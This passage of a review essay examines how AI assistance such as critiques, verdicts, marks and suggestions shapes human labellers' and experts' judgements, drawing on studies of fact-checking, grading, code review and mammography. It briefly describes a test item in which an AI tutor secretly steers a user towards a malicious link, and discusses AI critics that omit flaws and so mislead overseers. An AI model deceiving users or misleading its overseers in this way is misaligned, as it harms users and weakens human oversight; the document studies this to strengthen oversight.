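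Anchoring also made the annotations worse. Where the versions differed, a student who had not worked on the sentence ranked the alternatives without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of annotation. That preference rose to between 74% and 85% where a student had approved an analysis that only one parser had produced. Where both parsers had produced the same analysis and it differed from the human-based one, the judges were almost evenly split. Most of the damage therefore came from errors peculiar to a single parser. A developer with only one critic could not identify comments peculiar to that critic by comparing them with another's.

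The comparison has two weaknesses. A student had also corrected the human-based version after seeing someone else's answer, so anchoring may have affected it too. The judges came from the same small team, which had agreed on its conventions in weekly meetings, so they may have preferred annotations that followed those conventions.

Some older evidence points the other way. As Berzak and colleagues recount, the creators of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English text, found in 1993 that correcting a program's word-class tags was much faster than tagging from scratch and produced better, more consistent annotations. Many later projects adopted the method for that reason. Experts also don't accept everything they are shown. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that experts adopted the details an AI had extracted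 from text 60% of the time, and that extraction took 25% less time. Expertise probably weakens anchoring, but it doesn't remove it, as the MIT students show.

### Why agreement stops being a sign of quality

Project managers often judge labels by how well annotators agree. Agreement is good evidence that labels are correct when people work separately, because they seldom make the same mistake by chance, but not when they have all seen the same suggestion.

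Suppose labellers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them will agree on 58% of items, and the majority of five will be right on 84%. Suppose they then all see the same suggestion from an assistant on each item, and it is also right 70% of the time. Each labeller copies it on their own random half of the items and judges the rest alone. Individual accuracy is still 70%, but the majority of five is now right only 75% of the time, even though agreement between two labellers has risen to 68.5%. The labellers now make the same errors more often, so voting removes fewer of them, as does training a reward model on a large set of such labels.

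In real projects, errors do seem to be more systematic when people correct a program's output and more random when they work alone. Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot's (2010) study of word-class tagging for this finding. Lingren and colleagues (2014) studied this practice, called pre-annotation, on clinical trial announcements and were more favourable to it. Beck and colleagues point out that favourable studies often measure quality by agreement between annotators, which overstates quality if the same suggestions influenced all of them.

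Higher agreement among labellers can still be harmless. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 people to mark events in ambiguous surveillance-style videos and label each event as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with an AI's suggested segments and five without. The suggestions made the annotators more consistent with one another and cut the average annotation time by 23%. The annotations matched a consensus of the human annotators about equally well with and without suggestions. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly standardised where events begin and end. Most users of such data would lose little if annotators stopped disagreeing over whether a fight started at second 41 or second 43.

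That reassurance is limited, because the researchers built the consensus from all six annotations of each video. Half of the sessions were assisted, so if the suggestions had shifted annotators' judgements in one direction, they would have shifted the consensus too. A consensus of only unassisted annotators would have been a better test.

### Which wrong suggestions people let through

The experiment by Beck and colleagues addresses the objection about subjectivity more directly, because every item had a correct answer. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how. Each participant checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

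In the 2025 preprint, participants caught 82% of typing errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A's missing save option is likewise easier to spot than B's date error. By the same logic, labellers should reject a critic's false comment if a glance at the answer refutes it, and accept it more often if refuting it takes expertise.

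But these figures don't show that the suggestions caused the misses, because the study had no group that worked without suggestions, a limitation Beck and colleagues acknowledge. The scored tables also contained only four wrong figures, so one hard table could explain much of the gap. Another result suggests that difficulty was a large part of the explanation. For one table, from BlackBerry, the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, although simply deferring to the AI would have given them the right answer.

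Beck and colleagues confirm in the version published in 2026 that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. They had surveyed some of the participants a week before the task. Sceptics of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The preprint also reports that sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, though not enough to cancel their advantage. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the half of those surveyed who were more favourable to AI. Attitudes were not assigned at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain their results. Still, a company using the same critic could get different labels depending on whom it hires.

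The effort needed to reject a figure also had an effect. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy in the preprint was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but their answers moved towards the AI's suggestions. Many labelling forms also make accepting easier than correcting. In the CriticGPT experiments, for example, reviewers could keep a comment by doing nothing but had to write a new one to add a flaw.

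Two remedies made no meaningful difference to how participants treated suggestions. One was to show half of them three wrong suggestions at the start, which might have put them on their guard. The other was to offer the most accurate tenth a 75-pence bonus on top of a payment of £1.95. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or may have thought the bonus out of reach. An explicit warning may work better than experience of a few errors. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with medical tasks and found that they reduced the influence of a biased AI (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*).

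### Are harsh verdicts harder to overturn?

An AI critic is meant to find fault, so it matters whether people correct an AI's harsh judgements as readily as its lenient ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of its five parts were correct. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

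They measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who graded fairly would have a gap of 0, and one who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. For harsh suggestions, the average gap was 1.39 points when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. For lenient suggestions, the gap was about 1.9 with a colleague and 1.8 with an AI, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

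Teachers therefore corrected harsh grades less when they thought an AI had given them. This effect is small compared with the 1.39-point gap from the fair grade that remained even when the suggestion came from a colleague and the checklist nearly gave away the answer, so most of the deviation had nothing to do with AI. Anchoring on the suggested 5 is the natural explanation, but no teacher graded without a suggestion, so some of the gap may come from ordinary grading habits. Several teachers said, for example, that they take illness or learning difficulties into account. However, teachers on average corrected harsh AI grades more fully than they corrected lenient grades from either source.

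Megalokonomou's explanation, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper's evidence for this is mixed. In one analysis, teachers' belief in the AI's ability accounts for most of the effect. But teachers on average rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

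The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues caution against firm comparisons between groups. This fits Beck and colleagues' finding about people who favour automation. It also gives less reason to expect that hiring better-qualified labellers would solve the problem. If labellers treat AI critics as these teachers treated the AI grader, they would let some unjustified complaints stand, which would disadvantage whichever answer the critic had criticised more.

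### A suggested label is not a critique

In all of these experiments, the assistant gave people an answer they could accept as it stood. A critique instead gives a reason, which the labeller can check, and leaves the choice between the two answers open. This difference is the best objection to applying the evidence to preference labels, and there is reason to expect over-reliance to vary with the form of assistance.

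Critiques often imply a verdict even when they don't state one. If a critique reports a serious fault in answer A and none in answer B, most labellers will infer that it favours B. An experiment on hiring suggests how strongly an AI's known preference can influence people's choices. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of particular races. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without AI suggestions, but when the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time. The participants saw explicit recommendations, so the rate is probably lower for critiques that only imply one.

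More direct evidence comes from software developers who received real AI critiques. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 people, nearly all working professionals, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The participants reviewed short programs in which the researchers had planted problems ranging from duplicated code to errors of logic. Each developer reviewed one program alone and another starting from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend.

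On average, developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the issues were presumably real. It is more troubling that developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more minor issues than those who worked alone, but no more of the serious ones, and that they concentrated on the parts of the code GPT-4 had commented on. They saved no time and felt no more confident in their reviews.

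The objection is only partly right. People adopted most of each critique, even though it contained comments rather than a verdict and they were experienced enough to disagree. As with the vaccine conversations, the mix changed, this time towards minor problems.

The developers did not have to choose between two programs, and none of these researchers trained a reward model on the labels they collected. The evidence therefore covers only how the assistant's output affects what people write down. Whether a longer list of minor faults changes a preference depends on how labellers weigh those faults. A labeller who has confirmed four minor faults in A and none in B could still decide that B's one logic error matters more, if they have found it.

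## The case that the form of assistance decides the outcome

On one view, whether AI assistance improves or harms labels depends on what labellers see, which items they work on and how skilled they already are. The same AI model could therefore correct labels in one interface and distort them in another. Supporters and critics of AI assistance, by contrast, both tend not to distinguish between its forms. The most detailed evidence comes from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who varied how much of one fact-checking model's output people could see.

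### One fact-checker, ten displays

Raters decided whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct label.

The assistant was another Gemini model, which the researchers had trained to work in steps. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web and picked out quotations from the results. It explained what the quotations implied for each claim, then gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's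 confidence.

Over the full set, the model was right about 87.7% of sentences, while individual raters from Prolific working alone were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Human judgement adds most on these sentences, but the assistant is also most likely to mislead people there.

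The researchers then divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone. Eight groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, from search results alone to the complete output with verdicts and a confidence score. The last group saw two opposing outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. Every assisted group read warnings that the material could be misleading.

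Only one display raised accuracy on the 280 sentences by more than chance could easily explain. It showed the search results and the quotations the model had picked out, but none of the model's reasoning or verdicts.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
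| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts outperformed every other group when the assistant was right, but did far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancel out, so the fuller display appears to make little difference in the first column alone.

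Researchers typically define over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is incorrect, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). But that definition also counts mistakes people would have made anyway, and unaided raters got 38.5% of these sentences wrong. Jain and colleagues count only the errors above that rate. By this stricter measure, the quotations caused no over-reliance, while the reasoning and verdicts together caused a lot.

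The other displays suggest which parts of the assistance lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong. Raters also did significantly worse when they saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasons. Their accuracy fell by less when they saw a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict, and chance could explain the drop. Reasoning without a verdict is the closest of these displays to a critique, since it comments on particular claims and leaves the rating to the person. It helped when the assistant was right, but the result when the assistant was wrong is too uncertain to show that such comments are safe.

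A display can also avoid over-reliance by having no effect on raters. Raters who saw the two opposing outputs, or only the search results, did about as well as unaided raters whether the assistant was right or wrong. The opposing outputs contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and many raters may have ignored them.

Raters' effort and time do not explain the pattern. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus of an hour's pay for raters who reached 80% accuracy. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61% to 67%, but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. All the displays slowed people down. Those who saw only search results took longest and were no more accurate, so extra time alone cannot explain why the quotations helped.

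*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports the contrast between showing people evidence and giving them an explanation. Participants checked AI-generated answers against source documents. Those who saw relevant passages did as well as those who had the full document, and worked faster. An AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also sped people up, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

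The form of assistance does not always matter this much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving puzzles from a test called RAVEN were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with an AI's prediction. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference. Perhaps the form matters most when it gives people something they can check, such as a quotation that can settle whether a claim is true. A heatmap of the areas that influenced a model's answer doesn't let people check whether the answer is correct.

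### Sending people only the uncertain items

Jain and colleagues also tested confidence-based routing, which keeps the AI's rating when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other sentences to people. With the threshold at 62%, people rated 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% when people rated their share unaided, and 91.3% when they saw search results and quotations. This assistance raised the accuracy of people's majority vote by 13 points, from 71.3% to 84.5%, but it raised overall accuracy by only about two points because people rated just 15% of the sentences.

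Routing also changes which display works best. In the table, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations gains about 7 points when the assistant is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the fuller display would be better wherever the assistant was right more than about three-quarters of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that reached people, so quotations alone worked better. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the model was more confident.

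The same reasoning applies to critics. A developer who tests a critic on ordinary answers, where it is mostly right, may choose a display that states the critic's conclusions confidently. If the developer then uses human labellers only for difficult cases, the labellers will see that display where the conclusions are least reliable.

A developer should expect accuracy below 91.3%, for two reasons. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. They also collected the assisted ratings after the unaided ones, from a pool that included people who had already done the task, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

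### What happened when raters improved

A later wave of the experiment suggests that practice mattered a great deal. The raters came from the same pool but had more fact-checking experience, and their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% earlier. Quotations no longer significantly improved their accuracy. Raters who saw the complete output, with verdicts and a confidence score, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who worked alone.

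In this wave, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so most of the advantage quotations gave in the earlier experiment had disappeared. The most likely explanation is that newcomers benefited from quotations they would not have found themselves, while experienced raters had learned to find equally good evidence. The comparison is less well controlled than the earlier one because people could take part in more than one condition. Still, it gives a company with experienced labellers good reason not to rely on results from beginners.

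Assistance can still help skilled people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers to clinical questions with and without a language model's help. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35.4% of the time. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

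Physicians were less than twice as likely to accept good advice as bad, so their discernment explains only part of that ratio. The rest must come from the model having been right more often than the physicians when they disagreed. Jain and colleagues' practised raters, by contrast, were more accurate than the assistant on the sentences they received. A person's skill relative to the assistant's on the items at hand seems to matter more than expertise as such.

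### Candidate answers and sub-questions

Rishub Jain also led two follow-up projects that tried different assistance on other tasks. The earlier one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to deceptive behaviour by AI systems. For 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, the researchers showed participants the two answers the model rated most likely, with a short explanation of each.

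*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the later project, which was much larger, with 3,957 items and 416 raters. One form of assistance offered up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short rationale for each. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the problem into sub-questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

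| Assistance | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two likely answers (Xu and colleagues) | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% |
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Sub-questions, mostly with answers filled in (Shi and colleagues) | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

In the smaller experiment, assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. The 5.3-point rise when it was wrong could easily be chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. It does not count as over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' stricter measure, because accuracy did not fall below the unaided level. But unaided people were right on only 19.3% of the questions the AI got wrong, so their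 accuracy could not have fallen much.

Shi and colleagues report the more worrying pattern for anyone who relies on people to catch what the AI misses. Assistance barely changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without it, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with sub-questions. But on the items the AI got wrong, assisted raters were right far less often than unaided ones. Assisted raters made about as many errors overall, and more of their errors matched the AI's.

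The researchers do not claim that assistance caused these differences. They collected data for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also sorted items by whether the model was right when it answered independently, not by whether the advice each rater saw was right. For two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web when answering independently, but the assistant could not. On one of those sets, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers than without help, and the lack of search may account for much of that difference.

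People still seemed to favour the model's preferred answers when its ranking and confidence were withheld. In some cases, the model's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who picked from the list in those cases, only 11% chose the right answer when judging whether a message was deceptive, and 16% when choosing between two AI replies. The rationales for the wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or people may be prone to the same mistakes as the model.

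In the items most like preference labels, raters chose between two replies, and the original user's preference served as the correct answer. In one example, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and both replies listed the same four points. One of them ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unaided raters chose that reply, as the user had. Gemini's sub-questions included whether the reply's conclusion contained an irrelevant reference, with the answer "yes" already filled in. All three raters who saw this sub-question chose the other reply.

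None of the raters could see the earlier conversation, so they could not tell whether the film had come up before. The example shows how a comment about a single flaw could reverse a preference, but Shi and colleagues selected it because the assisted and unaided raters disagreed completely. Across the 412 reply pairs held out for testing, accuracy was 46.1% unaided, 50.2% with candidate answers and 44.7% with sub-questions. The differences from unaided accuracy are small and in opposite directions, and the "correct" answer reflected one person's taste.

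Confidence-based routing also worked less well in these projects. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, in a test too small to confirm an effect of that size. Their model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating correct answers from mistakes. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Routing helped in the fact-checking study because the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and developers cannot assume that this is true of every critic.

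### Evidence that arrives after the verdict

If evidence is safer than a verdict, developers might hope to make a verdict safe by encouraging people to look for evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested something close to this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. A randomly chosen half also received six guidelines, written by GPT-4, on what to look into when checking that answer.

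The guidelines did not improve accuracy. Participants who had them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer without any research would have done at least as well as either group. Experts reviewed the guidelines for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

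On average, participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One concluded that the AI must be right because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This habit is dangerous in specialist subjects, where a beginner's search will often miss the decisive objection.

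Jain and colleagues' raters used evidence well when they had not seen the assistant's verdict, while Recchia and colleagues' participants, who already knew the verdict, tended to find support for it. Seeing the verdict first could explain the difference, but so could the second study's harder subjects or its requirement that participants find the evidence themselves. Everyone who did research in that study saw GPT-4's answer first, so it can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that giving labellers time to check a critic that opens with a firm conclusion isn't enough to make that critic safe.

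Recchia and colleagues also give a reason for caution about studies in which assistance succeeds. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants were more likely to be right when they had exchanged fewer messages with the model. This pattern would be expected if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. That strategy raises average accuracy without anyone detecting an error in the model's answers, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

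### A correct verdict can still omit a flaw

All of these studies sort items by whether the AI's overall answer was right. That suits fact-checking, because a single false claim makes a sentence inaccurate. If a sentence contains two false claims and the assistant finds only one, its verdict of "inaccurate" is still correct, and so is the rating of anyone who copies it.

When people label preferences, the assistant may leave out the flaw that should decide the choice. The critique of the two order functions, for example, would count as a case where the assistant was right. Assistance looks most beneficial in such cases, yet this critique leads more labellers to choose the worse function.

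Evidence-only displays, which developers could also try using to collect preference labels, have this problem too, because a person or a model still has to choose the evidence. A model might quote three sources on one claim and none on another, and a rater could easily assume the second claim is sound. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by the final verdict, not by whether each intermediate step was correct. They therefore could not tell whether raters overlooked claims for which the model had found little evidence.

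Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case of omission. They also had GPT-5-mini break questions into sub-questions, which people helped answer before the model combined the results. One question was whether an AI tutor had behaved suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, during which it secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten sub-questions about gardening and none about the tutor's conduct. This method got every deception item in the test wrong. Answering every gardening question correctly would not have helped people find the deception, but because the model wrote the final answers, the failure does not show that people had stopped looking for it.

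## Do labellers stop looking for flaws the critique leaves out?

The views described so far differ on whether critiques make labellers search less for flaws themselves or only add to what they notice. In the earlier figures for the two order functions, each effect accounts for half of the shift towards the worse function.

The best evidence comes from radiology, where software has marked suspicious areas on X-rays for more than two decades. The marks seem to make people worse at finding what the software missed, by a few percentage points to more than twenty. There is less evidence from text, and it is mixed.

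### Marks that missed the cancer

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram, or breast X-ray, that might show cancer. A specialist reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied what readers do when the software fails. They chose mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. In the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only other areas in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

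Twenty readers saw the images with the marks and found surprisingly few of the cancers. To check whether the cases were hard, the researchers then showed the same images without marks to 19 other readers.

| Patients | Correct decisions without marks | Correct decisions with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, only other areas marked | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 46% | 21% |
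| No cancer | 87–88% | 92–94% |

Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. With those six cancers excluded, readers recalled 54% of the patients with unmarked cancers when they worked alone and 33% when they had the software. Where the software had marked only other areas, they recalled 67% alone and 55% with the software.

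The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the table gives some reason to worry about this. Readers with marks also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, although that difference could be due to chance. They recalled fewer healthy patients too. Perhaps they were more reluctant to recall anyone, which would make them miss more cancers, especially on doubtful images. The marks probably caused some of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but it is hard to say how much.

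All the readers who saw the software's marks had used it in an earlier trial, where it found most cancers. The researchers did not tell them that it would do much worse on the new images, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five of the ten found its marks more useful than before, because fewer were distracting. A critic that makes fewer comments could likewise seem better to labellers while missing more flaws.

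### The same readers with and without marks

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, avoided the problem of comparing different people by reanalysing the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had judged the same cases once with the software's marks and once without. The marks had made no significant difference to how many patients with cancer the readers recalled. The new analysis looked at individual features of the images in 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert had identified 82 cancerous features in these cases, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

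With the software, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to note the cancerous features it marked and 4.7 points less likely to note those it missed. Both changes were statistically significant, but they nearly cancelled out, which explains why the trial had found no effect. This is the strongest evidence that people find less of what an assistant leaves out, because it compares the same readers with and without the software.

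The loss was much smaller than in the 2004 study, which may exaggerate the effect because cancers that software misses are often faint, and readers are probably easier to sway about faint features. The 2004 study also compared two groups that may have differed in other ways.

The 2008 analysis also found that about 13.5% of recalls in these cases were right for the wrong reason, because the reader had picked out a harmless area and missed the cancer. A labeller can likewise choose the better answer without noticing the flaw that makes the other one worse, so correct labels are weak evidence that labellers are still finding flaws the critique leaves out.

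### Attention, early stopping and silence

A mark could have this effect in several ways. It may draw attention away from the rest of the image. People may stop searching early once they have checked the mark. They may also notice something unmarked and dismiss it because it has no mark. More time might help a person who stops early, but it would do little for one who saw the flaw and decided it was harmless.

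In a 2012 experiment described in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eye movements as they searched a display for a target. A red circle sometimes surrounded the target and sometimes something else. People looked at less of the display when circles were present, and they were more likely to miss a target when a circle was in the wrong place. People did not respond faster, as is typical when they stop searching early, so a shift of attention seems a better explanation than early stopping, although other features of the design make this uncertain.

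Moher and colleagues then tested early stopping directly. They asked 163 people, most of them online, to look for a letter T among Ls on a background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group never saw circles. In the displays with a T, a circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for a second group and 25% of the time for a third. In the rest of those displays, the circle surrounded an L.

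| Measure | No circles | Circle usually right | Circle usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found, overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| Average time to answer correctly that there was no T, with a circle on an L | 4.4 s | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

The time in the "No circles" column is for displays without a circle. Reliable circles improved results overall but made people much worse at finding uncircled Ts. People with reliable circles also gave up about a second sooner when there was nothing to find. People with unreliable circles searched as long as people with no circles and found as many of the uncircled Ts.

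Stopping early was therefore at least partly a strategy. When circles were usually right, a circle on an L meant there was probably no T anywhere, and participants had some sense of this. On average, they put the chance of a T elsewhere at 23% in the group with reliable circles and 37% in the other. If labellers behave the same way, a better critic will omit fewer flaws, but people will be less likely to find each one it omits.

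Some of the effect seems involuntary. In an earlier experiment by Moher, people also gave up searching sooner when the display contained an eye-catching item that was never the target. Kunar and Watson told participants to ignore the marks completely, which reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

The largest loss in the 2004 study came on images with no marks at all. Attention and this kind of early stopping don't easily explain it, because there were no marks to draw the eye or to check. The absence of marks is a better explanation. The software placed about two marks per patient on average, most of them on healthy tissue, so readers may have learned that an image without marks was probably normal. Alberdi and colleagues had reason to believe that some readers noticed an abnormality and then reinterpreted it because the software had not marked it. Readers were instructed to examine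 the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. If they did so, the marks could still have changed how they interpreted what they had found.

This matters for preference labels because a critique may comment on only one of the two answers. In the order example, B is like the unmarked mammogram. A labeller who noticed something odd about B's dates might decide it wasn't a bug, reasoning that a real bug would have appeared in the critique.

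Marks on an image do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. On images with a correctly placed box, the radiologists looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs than without boxes, and took about five seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate.

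Twelve of the chest X-rays showed a lesion but had no boxes. One radiologist found eight of these lesions alone but only two in the session with boxes. The other two found slightly more with boxes: one found eight instead of seven, and the other found seven instead of five. The radiologist who found fewer with boxes had agreed with the boxes on about 95% of all images. Three people are too few to show what is typical, but a modest average loss could come from a minority of labellers who rely almost completely on the critic.

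### Who wrote the criticisms of the summaries?

The summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues is a first test on text, because they recorded which criticisms labellers took from the model. For every 100 criticisms from unaided labellers, assisted labellers submitted about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the model. Assisted labellers therefore wrote only about 50 themselves, half as many as unaided labellers.

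Labellers may have searched as hard as before and still written fewer criticisms of their own, because the model had already named flaws they would otherwise have found. Suppose that was true of 50 of the 100 adopted comments. With the same effort, they would then have had 50 criticisms left to write, which is how many they wrote. If the overlap was only 20, they would have had 80 left, so they missed 30 by searching less. If it was 70, they would have had 30 left, so they found 20 more than expected.

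The overlap was probably substantial. Saunders and colleagues thought the model was unlikely to produce a criticism that no labeller would have written, because it had learned from the same pool of labellers. But the labeller assigned to a particular summary might not have noticed a flaw that someone else in the pool would have.

The time labellers took does not settle the question either. Those with assistance took slightly longer, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of criticisms found. Assisted labellers also had up to eight comments to read, which left less time for their own search. They were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some may have checked the model's comments against the relevant lines and skipped the rest.

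The small rise in "valid and novel" criticisms may not show that labellers kept looking for flaws themselves. Saunders and colleagues do not define "novel", but they report the figure in a check on whether labellers found the flaw that a summary's author had planted, so the word most likely means any criticism other than that flaw. Criticisms copied from the model could then count as novel, and the rise may have come entirely from them. If "novel" instead meant absent from the model's list, the rise would be direct evidence that labellers had not stopped searching.

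The data that Saunders and colleagues released could help decide between the two readings, because they include both the model's comments and the criticisms labellers wrote. A researcher could count the criticisms that were missing from the model's list for the same summary, and compare the number from assisted labellers with the number from unaided ones. A lower number from assisted labellers would be evidence that they searched less for flaws themselves.

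### Planted problems in code

The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues is a better test because the researchers knew which problems they had planted. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of them on average. Developers who started from one of these reviews reported a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers who worked alone.

If the reviews helped developers find problems they would otherwise have missed, but the total didn't change, then developers must have missed other problems they would otherwise have found. Suppose there are 100 planted problems, and developers find 50 with or without a review. If GPT-4 names 42 and the assisted developers keep them all, they find only 8 of the other 58. The review caused no loss only if unaided developers would also find all 42 of the problems GPT-4 named and only 8 of the rest. It is more plausible that they would find, say,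 30 of the 42 and 20 of the rest, in which case the review would have cut detection of the problems it didn't name from 20 to 8.

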